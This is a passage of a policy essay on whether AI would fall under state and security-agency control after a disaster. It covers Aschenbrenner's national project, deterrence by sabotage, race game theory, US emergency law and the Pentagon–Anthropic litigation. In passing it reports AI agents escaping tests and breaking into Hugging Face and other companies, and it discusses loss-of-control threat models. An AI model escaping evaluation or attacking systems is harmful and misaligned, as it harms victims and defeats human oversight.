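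Aschenbrenner may be right about the companies but expect too much of the government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national project might work, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but warns that a national project would be hard to secure too. *Implications of the AI security gap* adds that security good enough to stop a state attacker would greatly slow safety research, along with everything else. Aschenbrenner argues that the government will eventually insist on such security anyway, and that introducing it in a hurry would slow research even more.

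### How a lead could buy time

Aschenbrenner's main safety argument is that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to stop and check its work. Suppose tests of whether a new system follows instructions give ambiguous results, and engineers want to delay the next training run by three months. A country with a lead of one or two years would stay ahead despite the delay, but one with a lead of one or two months could lose first place, so the engineers' superiors would be tempted to carry on. Aschenbrenner regards security against theft as a condition of safety, because a rival that steals the weights immediately turns a long lead into a short one and can run the model without its safeguards.

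The argument depends on the leader being willing to slow down, which Futerman doubts, and on researchers knowing what to do with the extra time. A one-year lead helps if the remaining work is to run more tests or fix a known fault, but if nobody has a workable method, it may do little more than delay failure slightly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for doing this with superintelligence, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

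### Why he expects the state to step in

Aschenbrenner compares the coming change to the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. In late February 2020, hardly anyone in power took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend trillions of dollars. He expects officials to be similarly slow to act on AI until something frightens them, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies in AI labs. A recoverable disaster could easily be one of these events.

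He thinks the laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and work under contract, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, so the government wouldn't need to buy them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the most dangerous period, companies would return to developing civilian products, and the United States would offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

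Aschenbrenner also makes a constitutional argument, that a company executive in sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The armed forces could already do that, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained them. By contrast, he says, the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He recommends Senate confirmation for the project's senior officials, because even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He is less sure that the government would run the project well.

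According to Futurism, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed a similar view in March 2026. He said it might be better if governments built artificial general intelligence, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

### Deterrence in place of a single project

Other advocates of a national-security approach think Aschenbrenner's project would be a serious mistake. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that China would try to stop it, because the United States could use the system to dominate China if it kept control, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. A huge computing site in the desert would also be easy to see by satellite and to attack.

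Their alternative combines deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness. They call the deterrence part *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power watches the others' largest AI projects and threatens to disable any that looks like a bid for dominance. It might begin by spying, then secretly sabotage a training run, then openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb the site only if all that failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists. They want the powers to stabilise it by agreeing in advance what each step means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that merely runs consumer services.

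Non-proliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, help companies guard their model weights, and press those companies to block harmful requests. Competitiveness covers ordinary ways of strengthening a country, such as making chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan, adopting AI in the armed forces, and writing laws for AI agents.

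Under this plan, security agencies would put less effort into building superintelligence and more into preventing anyone from building it recklessly. That could make later systems safer, because Hendrycks and colleagues are particularly worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. They imagine ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person, and think a state that ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control. They note that in the 1940s the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above ten per cent.

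The threat only works if a state can find the dangerous project, damage it enough to matter and keep the response from escalating into war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question the last two conditions in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. It is unclear whether cyber-attacks would do enough damage, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that still looks harmless. Secret sabotage could also create new hazards. If a foreign agency corrupts a model's training, the engineers may be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault, and may release a system that neither side understands.

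### What the safety claims must assume

Advocates of national-security control make several independent claims about safety, so a government could act on one without accepting the rest.

Some tests may require secret knowledge. To find out whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, testers need to know which methods work, and Hendrycks and colleagues remark that most discussion of such weapons is secret. A company's chemists might pass a model because they did not recognise a correct answer. This is a good reason to give cleared government scientists access to models before release. Those scientists don't need to own the model or direct its development, but they must be able to tell the company enough about a failure for engineers to fix it. Researchers don't, however, need weapons secrets to study whether a model deceives its testers.

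A state can also halt a project that a company would continue. Axios describes AI company researchers and executives in September 2026 urging outsiders to restrain the whole industry, because each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone. But state control helps only if the officials who can order a halt are willing to do so. In the same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". An official who believed this would be a poor choice to decide on a delay. Companies also sometimes stop without an order, as OpenAI did that summer when it paused some of its development after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

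A single national project could end competition among domestic companies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked as one organisation, none would have to skip a test for fear that another would release first. This would help a great deal if most of the pressure came from domestic rivals, but much less if it came from China, which the merged project would still be racing. A merger would also remove the independent teams that can now find faults in one another's models.

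Finally, security budgets are large. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American national income, and Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and power. Nuclear submarines are some evidence that military money can pay for careful engineering. But the budget Aschenbrenner describes is mainly for building AI faster. If a project spent ten times as much on safety but a hundred times as much on capability, its safety researchers would have more systems to check per dollar of funding, and those systems would be more powerful.

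### Public ownership without the security state

Government ownership differs from control by security agencies. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argued for ownership in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked real companies. His *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* starts from AI developers' own warnings, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the strongest systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes. No government lets a company own a nuclear weapon, and international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear power. Daalder argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, states should also own it and regulate it globally.

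He suggests that the European Union should buy Anthropic, because the EU has shown a commitment to regulation and safety, though he admits the idea sounds outlandish. He does not propose an American military project.

One of Daalder's readers objected that nuclear control worked because bombs need rare material and visible factories, and that AI has no such bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck, since few companies can make them and the largest models need enormous numbers of them. The comparison is also weak because an AI agent may act in ways its owner did not intend, whereas a warhead does nothing until somebody launches it. Deciding who owns a warhead therefore settles most of the question of who can use it, but selling an AI company to Brussels would not change how its model behaves. New owners would make the model safer only if they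 tested more, released less or stopped sooner.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist and longtime critic of American security agencies, wants public ownership for other reasons. He wrote a column for the news outlet Zeteo on 30 October 2026 and reprinted it on his own site three days later. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) says he wrote it to make the American left more ambitious about taking over a dangerous industry that is "embedding itself within the Security State". He wants the government to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners, and suggests using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. He treats the question as one of sovereignty and thinks the public should win against a few very rich men.

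These proposals show that nationalization and securitization can happen separately. Aschenbrenner would put AI under the national-security state but could leave the companies in private hands. Daalder and Ackerman would end private ownership without aiming for American supremacy. A government could also nationalize an AI company through ordinary politics, by passing a law and paying the shareholders, as France did with whole industries in the 1980s.

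Ackerman's version is less separate from national-security control than his aims suggest. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, tells readers that their lives depend on seizing it, and relies on a defence statute for the seizure. This is in effect a securitizing move that treats the public as what needs protection and the owners as the threat. A president who used that statute to take over an AI company might then hand it to the agencies Ackerman distrusts, because they would be the most prepared to run it.

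### The Manhattan trap

The strongest challenge to a government race starts from its supporters' premises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) adopt two premises that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on, without claiming that either is true. The first is that whichever country builds superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Aschenbrenner needs both because coming second would be tolerable without that advantage, and there would be nobody to race against if rivals were uninformed. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both premises should expect three dangers.

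The first is the war that Futerman had already warned of, in which a nuclear-armed rival makes a limited attack on the data centres before its own deterrent stops working. The United States could avoid such an attack only if China failed to understand what was at stake, if the project stayed hidden, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning the race. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. A project so large is unlikely to stay hidden. China would think it had a good chance of winning only if the contest were close, and then nobody would have time to spare for safety.

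A lead long enough to allow a pause also gives the rival a reason to attack, which weakens the claim that a lead buys time. If China can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if it can't, sabotage or attack becomes its best remaining option.

The second danger is loss of control, because a system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in AI, since other states would have time to catch up or intervene if AI improved slowly. But a sudden leap also leaves engineers the least time to understand what they have built, and it is when methods that worked on the last system are most likely to fail on the next.

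The third danger is tyranny at home, which Kokotajlo also feared. Aschenbrenner trusts the old checks on military power. But those checks work partly because soldiers can refuse an illegal order, which would not stop a coup that needed no soldiers.

The war argument is the least certain of the three. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival's project. If so, a country might build a long lead without provoking a war, and Aschenbrenner's argument would regain some of its force. But a disaster would probably make leaders take AI much more seriously. Rendall and colleagues also think an attack would be more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

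### If the rival races regardless

The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that China may race whatever the United States does. In remarks that Axios reported, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Hendrycks and his co-authors also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that are meant to trigger the pause, and there is no reliable way to check that everyone has stopped.

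Katzke and Futerman use game theory to respond, and think the contest is a *trust dilemma*, in which racing makes sense only if the other side races. The reply treats it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, but their explanation requires this order.) A state that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, because it would get 10 points instead of 2.

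Their numbers also show how much trust is needed. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Inspections could be far from perfect and still give that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman think that even a lone racer faces war, loss of control and tyranny. If a government believed that racing alone was worth 9, it would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would not race. If it believed the value was above 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous winning the race would be, and each government will act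 on its own estimate.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, includes this disagreement in a larger model. Two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and how bad each side thinks an uncontrolled system would be. When both sides expect very great harm from an uncontrolled system, both pause. When they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race, an outcome called Preemption. In a third outcome, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it.

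Subversion complicates Aschenbrenner's argument because it describes a leader using its lead to work on safety. The pause that makes the leader's system safer also gives a less worried rival its best chance to win. It also complicates Katzke and Futerman's argument, since it shows that a rival may not match one government's caution. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause are limited now but improving, as more people see uncontrolled AI as a grave danger. A disaster could speed up this shift if both governments drew the same lesson from it.

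In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race. They recommended that the United States work on safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that might not otherwise happen. They could be wrong about China's intentions, and a government that relied on their judgment would want a way to find out early.

Even if a rival were certain to race, that would not be enough to justify an American project. The United States could also try to slow the rival by restricting its chips or threatening to disable its data centres, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. If a Chinese system escaped control, Americans would be in danger whether or not their own government had been racing. A faster American project would protect them from that only if it finished first, stayed under control, and could then stop the Chinese one.

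## The view that state control will grow by steps and should be divided or resisted

Aschenbrenner's project would begin with a decision that everyone could recognise as a takeover. Other writers doubt that such a moment will come and expect officials to gain control over AI laboratories piece by piece, through reporting rules, contracts and rights of access, until the companies still belong to their shareholders but can release little without permission. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, compares the process to a ratchet. After each scare officials overreach, and critics then force them to give up some, but not all, of the new control. If he is right, a disaster would speed up something already under way, and it matters a great deal who holds each new power and whether anyone can take it back.

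### Control without ownership

*Soft nationalization* is growing government control over private AI companies through rules, contracts and access rights, without a change of ownership. *Hard nationalization* is government ownership or direct operation of a company or its models. The term "soft nationalization" was proposed as a forecast, not as advice. That forecast treated a Manhattan Project for AI as unlikely because investors had put more than a trillion dollars into the industry, and because laboratories such as Google's were tied into the rest of their parent companies. American officials also mostly believe that competition between private firms gave the country its lead.

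Officials could get most of what they want without taking over a company. They could station a permanent inspector in each laboratory, as the nuclear regulator does at reactors. They could require a licence for the largest training runs, security clearances for leading researchers, or a government seat on the board. A frightened government might combine several of these powers, and would take over a company only if that failed.

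The term can be applied too broadly. Nearly every industry is regulated, and inspecting restaurant kitchens is not usually called nationalization. The term fits better when officials decide what a company builds, who may use it and when it goes on sale.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article from June 2026, arranges the likely American path in stages:

1. **Visibility.** Laboratories report incidents, test results and large computing clusters to the government, and meet its security requirements.
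2. **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over some training runs and releases, and over which customers may use the riskiest capabilities.
3. **Operational integration.** Laboratories develop some models in secret, come to depend on defence contracts, and receive chips and electricity on terms the state sets.
4. **Ownership.** The government takes over a company, but only if the earlier stages fail or a crisis strikes.

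By mid-2026, much of the first stage and some of the second were in place in the United States. Laboratories were voluntarily submitting models for testing to CAISI, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, and a June executive order invited them to show new models to federal agencies up to 30 days before release. The Cairo Review reports that several executives already believed the government expected this early access. It also interprets a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, as early contingency planning.

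According to The Cairo Review, four developments could push Washington further toward state control. A model might cross a recognised threshold, for example by making biological engineering much easier, particularly if its maker admitted that general release was unsafe. Officials might learn of a major training run too late to examine it. The armed forces might come to depend on AI for targeting or cyber operations, and demand guaranteed access and the right to override the maker's limits. Finally, China might make a breakthrough, or combine its best models with its armed forces in a way that seemed to threaten the American lead.

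A disaster could combine several of these. If an AI agent that nobody in government had examined brought down a power grid, officials would have evidence of a dangerous capability and proof that they had missed it. Some of them would also want the capability. The Cairo Review lists a catastrophic cyber or biological incident among the conditions for outright nationalization, so a government might skip the middle stages after a disaster.

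The stages may not come in the order listed. In June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public shareholdings in the leading laboratories, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. If a government bought a tenth of a laboratory for the profits, it would be a part owner before it had any reliable way to inspect the laboratory's models.

### Why Beijing would steer its laboratories

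The Cairo Review article says China has little reason to nationalize its laboratories, though it agrees with many people in Washington that China could do so overnight. Chinese officials can already make companies register their models, review their cybersecurity, allocate scarce computing power, and bring in state-owned firms as partners and customers. They can also simply tell a company what the party expects. The article calls this *state steering*.

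Seizing a laboratory could also destroy what Beijing wants to control. The best Chinese laboratories rely on sought-after engineers, open research networks and paying customers. Even if the state gave a seized laboratory more chips than any competitor, it could easily fall behind if its fifty best researchers left and the others needed a ministry's approval for each experiment. Chinese policy documents discuss pay, movement between firms and institutes, and support for private companies at length, which suggests that the planners are aware of this risk.

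The Cairo Review says Beijing might go further if an indispensable laboratory resists guidance, a serious safety or political incident occurs, a war or crisis breaks out, the United States reaches a dangerous capability first, or companies move their computing beyond the state's reach. Even then, it says, tighter licences, compulsory access and more party officials inside companies would probably come before any change of ownership. Chinese officials therefore risk steering so heavily that researchers lose the freedom to experiment, while American officials risk leaving companies alone until a crisis and then having to improvise.

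The forecast for China is based mainly on the tools its officials have and on how they write about industry in calm periods. They have sometimes acted much more abruptly, as when they wiped out most of the private tutoring business in 2021. Even if they prefer to steer industry now, they might not after a disaster that killed many people.

### What American law allows

No single American law covers taking charge of an AI company, so officials would have to use older statutes, written mostly to deal with factories, weapons and foreign enemies.

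The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a general power to direct industry. Under it, the president can allocate scarce materials, demand information, and make companies accept government orders and fill them first. President Biden used the act in his 2023 executive order to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. An order to supply the Pentagon with an existing model before other customers would fit the act well. It is much less clear that the act could force a company to retrain a model without its safety restrictions, because the company does not sell such a product. The act no longer allows the kind of confiscation Ackerman proposes, because its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

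*Export controls* let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so a broad order may be hard to obey without cutting off customers at home. According to Leicht, such controls temporarily took Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market entirely in 2026. The controls generally don't cover information that is already published. In the 1990s, the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Leicht cites the fight over encryption as a rare case in which a modern state failed to control a technology.

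The main *emergency economic powers* come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, he can block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. President Biden relied on the act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. The act is hard to use against an American laboratory with American owners, although a foreign investor or customer might give the government grounds to use it. The act also exempts informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a chatbot company would probably invoke it too.

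*Invention secrecy orders* are narrower. If a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The inventor can claim compensation, but may go to prison for violating the order. Several thousand orders are in force, and because they are mostly secret, outsiders can't tell whether an AI company has received one. A laboratory can avoid these orders by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

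*Classification* restricts information to people with a clearance and a need to know. Under the executive order that governs it, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own research does not become secret just because it is dangerous. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act can make even privately discovered facts secret from the start. But the government can classify its own tests of a company's model, and a company that wants government contracts may agree to much wider secrecy. The June 2026 order provided for classified testing, and Leicht reports a plan to classify the decisions on which models count as frontier models. Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can seldom check whether they have.

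Finally, *procurement exclusions* let an agency remove a supplier's products from its systems and from work that contractors do for it. These rules govern government purchases, so in principle the supplier can still sell to everyone else. The Pentagon used them against Anthropic in 2026.

### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that soldiers needed the steel and that his general powers as president allowed the seizure. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered granting such a power in 1947 but declined.

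Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. In his view, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies what Congress wants. A president who seized OpenAI by decree, citing an emergency, would be in much the same position as Truman.

This protection could disappear quickly after a disaster. Jackson's test restrains a president who acts alone, but Congress might authorise a takeover within days of mass deaths, which would move the president from the weakest position to the strongest. The owners could still demand compensation under the Constitution, which would make it expensive to seize a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but would not prevent it. A new law might not even be necessary, because the Selective Service Act already lets the president take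 over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It is unclear whether a data centre and a trained model would count as such a plant.

In securitization theory's terms, Congress is an audience. The courts can enforce its refusal, but they can do much less once it has consented.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has tested how much control officials can exert without seizing anything, though it did not follow a disaster. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to allow the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, formerly called the Defense Department, wanted Claude for "all lawful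 uses".

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced that they were dropping Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The Pentagon therefore did not need to compel Anthropic, and it could have let the contract end normally. Instead it designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk* under two statutes that Congress wrote to protect government systems from sabotage.

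Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and the outcomes depended on a few words that differ between the two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, while Section 4713 of Title 41 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product.

In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic, first in a temporary order on 26 March and then in a final judgment on 27 August. She held that a supplier which openly enforced the terms of its contract was not an adversary committing sabotage. The government had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and had barred defence contractors from any dealings with the company, even on civilian work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary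 Judgment* (2026) calls the record supporting the government's actions "slim".

In April the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while the case went on. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges noted that the Pentagon had been using Claude in military operations. They were unwilling to manage the department's AI purchases during an active conflict to spare one company a financial loss. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. That was more than six months after the designation, longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed for removing Claude from its systems.

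Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national-security threat.

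Katsas's worry is reasonable. A commander has to know whether a missile-defence system will work, and a supplier's private rules can make that uncertain. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the same case for the Pentagon, arguing that a company can decline the government's business but can't keep control over lawful military uses of something the armed forces depend on. But this supports choosing another supplier, which the Pentagon had already done, more strongly than it supports a legal rule under which training a model to refuse a task can make its developer a security risk. Other defence suppliers may now drop safety restrictions that officials dislike, which would make the next model less safe.

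The damage to Anthropic has been limited so far. The majority noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion. The ban also covers only defence work. However, National Law Review points out that contractors may find it simplest to stop using Claude everywhere, because they can't easily tell whether their accounting software counts as part of a defence contract.

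As of 20 November 2026 both results stand. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin's permanent injunction covers the designation under section 3252, while the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

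### Dividing the control

Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks security control of AI is coming because the dangers are real and governments will not accept the assurances companies can offer. A company can say that thieves would need time to copy its model, or that few people will get past its safeguards, but intelligence officials want assurance that no one will do either. Companies also rarely resist, partly because they fear something worse and partly because some of their leaders are frightened by what they have built.

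He also thinks state control could last. In his view, states have usually managed to lock down powerful technologies, and they could control advanced AI through the large data centres and scarce chips it depends on. A government that controlled these could also use its own AI systems to watch for anybody trying to catch up. A small group in the executive branch might then hold a very powerful technology, with nobody outside the group able to correct its mistakes.

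Leicht therefore wants to divide authority before the next shock. He would keep civilian agencies involved so that AI does not become the exclusive business of the intelligence services. He wants Congress to pass at least a modest law soon, and favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. He would also give outside evaluators a formal role in testing models and investigating accidents. One precedent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after an air crash but can't write the rules for airlines. Investigators with similar powers could tell the government what had gone wrong without deciding who should control AI.

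Leicht's case for evaluators is partly tactical. Intelligence agencies will claim that only they have the expertise and secure facilities to judge frontier models, and that claim will persuade fewer people if outside organisations are already better at testing than the National Security Agency. He points to METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and says many safety researchers would be far less comfortable with an ill-equipped intelligence agency doing that work.

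One practical weakness of the plan is that evaluators can examine only what companies and agencies show them. If officials classify the tests, evaluators will need a clearance to check them and may then be unable to publish what they find. A law could guarantee access, but the evaluators would then depend on that law, so Leicht's proposals are less independent of one another than his case for many small interventions suggests. Dividing authority can also slow a response. If a second attack might follow within days, waiting for three bodies to approve an order could do more harm than a mistake by one. It would be safer to let a single official halt a model at once and require the other bodies to approve any extension.

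Leicht accepts that a law passed quickly will probably be worse than one Congress takes time over, but he thinks delay is riskier because legislators tend to give power away in a crisis. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers and passed Congress about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

### Keeping the state at a distance

Dean Ball is more alarmed by the agencies themselves. He was a senior policy adviser in the White House before he joined OpenAI to work on frontier AI policy. Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* reports that he criticised the government on a podcast for moving model testing into classified programmes run by the intelligence community. Ball fears "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated", with serious consequences for civil liberties. He estimated that about fifteen people were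 improvising policy without much knowledge of AI.

Intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest as overseers, because they use the models they would be judging. Suppose the National Security Agency tests a model and finds that it is exceptionally good at breaking into foreign networks. A regulator would see a reason to delay the release, but a spy agency might want to keep the model for itself and not disclose the flaws the model exploits. Ball also has an interest, since OpenAI earns more when more customers can buy its models, but the conflict he describes would exist regardless of his interest.

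Ball also pointed out that while the Pentagon appeared to be winding down its contracts with Anthropic, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, had reportedly honoured the company's two limits. This suggests that an intelligence agency can accept a supplier's restrictions when it wants the product enough.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, rejects the premise that AI is too important to leave to competing companies. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he opposes both government ownership and "soft" nationalization. He uses the latter term more narrowly than most, for public shareholdings and profit-sharing deals such as those Trump's officials had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the large AI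 companies. Thierer argues that once the state is a part-owner, officials will choose which firms and technical methods deserve support, and the country will lose the trial and error through which competing companies discover what works. He would deal with AI's dangers through broad taxes and through regulations that apply to everyone.

This is mainly an argument about innovation, but part of it also applies to safety. If five companies use five different safeguards, an accident at one may reveal a fault that the others don't share. If a government imposed a single method, any fault in it would affect every company.

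Thierer's position is hardest to defend in the weeks after a disaster. Competition also pressures companies to release models early, and one careless company can harm people who never dealt with it. He could answer that strict general rules can coexist with private ownership, as they do in aviation. He and Leicht would then disagree over timing and trust. Leicht doubts that frightened officials will settle for general rules, and would rather shape the control they demand than argue against it and lose.

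Both of them could also object that a crackdown on the most closely watched American laboratories might leave more people using systems that nobody supervises. The Cairo Review expects unpredictable American restrictions to drive foreign customers towards open Chinese models, which users can download and run themselves. Leicht observes that users can also train the safeguards out of such models.

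### What lapses and what persists

Some emergency powers end unless somebody renews them, while others continue until somebody stops them.

| Power | When it ends | What tends to keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Most of it expires unless Congress renews it | Congress has renewed it repeatedly since 1950 |
| Export controls | The main statute has no general end date, but officials can lift a particular control | Officials have to decide that the technology no longer matters |
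| Emergency economic powers | An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it | Presidents renew routinely, and one emergency over Iran dates from 1979 |
| Invention secrecy orders | After a year unless the government renews them | An order made in a national emergency can last until the emergency ends |
| Procurement exclusion | When the agency withdraws it or a court strikes it down | Contractors have already switched to other suppliers |
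| Classification | On a date set for each document, often ten or twenty-five years away | Agencies can claim exemptions, and outsiders can't see what they are asking for |

A new president can undo much of what the last one did. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for its reporting duties. Congress has a harder time ending an emergency that the president wants to keep, because the president can veto the attempt and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

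Informal control may last longest, because there is no statute to expire and no order for a judge to strike down. Leicht describes companies that consult officials before each release, although no law requires it, because they remember what happened when officials felt left out. Such habits closely resemble the settled routines that Hansen thought especially hard to reverse. A laboratory that has built a secure site, hired cleared staff and come to depend on Pentagon money would also lose a lot by ending the arrangement, as would the officials whose careers depend on it.

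The PATRIOT Act's history suggests that *desecuritization*, the return of an issue to ordinary politics, might require legislators to know how the state uses its new powers. Congress put end dates on several of the act's surveillance powers and then kept extending them. The National Security Agency secretly used one of these powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it, and let the underlying power lapse in 2020. The end dates gave legislators regular chances to reconsider the powers, but legislators made little use of those chances until they knew what the agency was doing.

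An emergency law on AI would therefore need an end date and a way for outsiders to learn how officials were using it. It could require officials to publish how many models they had delayed and their reasons in general terms, let an independent body see the information they withheld, and protect employees who report abuses to Congress. It would also have to keep a civilian regulator staffed and competent throughout the emergency. Otherwise, when the end date arrived, the security agencies could truthfully tell Congress that nobody else was able to do the work.

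## Does a disaster put AI in the hands of security agencies?

Disasters haven't always strengthened security agencies. Governments answered some with new military and police powers, and others with inspectors, lawsuits or a referendum. Yet critics of national-security control, its supporters and the writers who expect it to grow gradually all assume that a disaster would strengthen the agencies.

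### Where earlier shocks led

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and quickly moved power to security agencies. Congress authorised military force within days and passed the PATRIOT Act in October. The following year it created the Department of Homeland Security out of 22 existing agencies. Private companies had also failed, since the airlines had hired the contractors who screened the hijackers. But Congress treated the airlines largely as victims. It gave them up to $15 billion in cash and loan guarantees, and made a new federal agency responsible for screening passengers.

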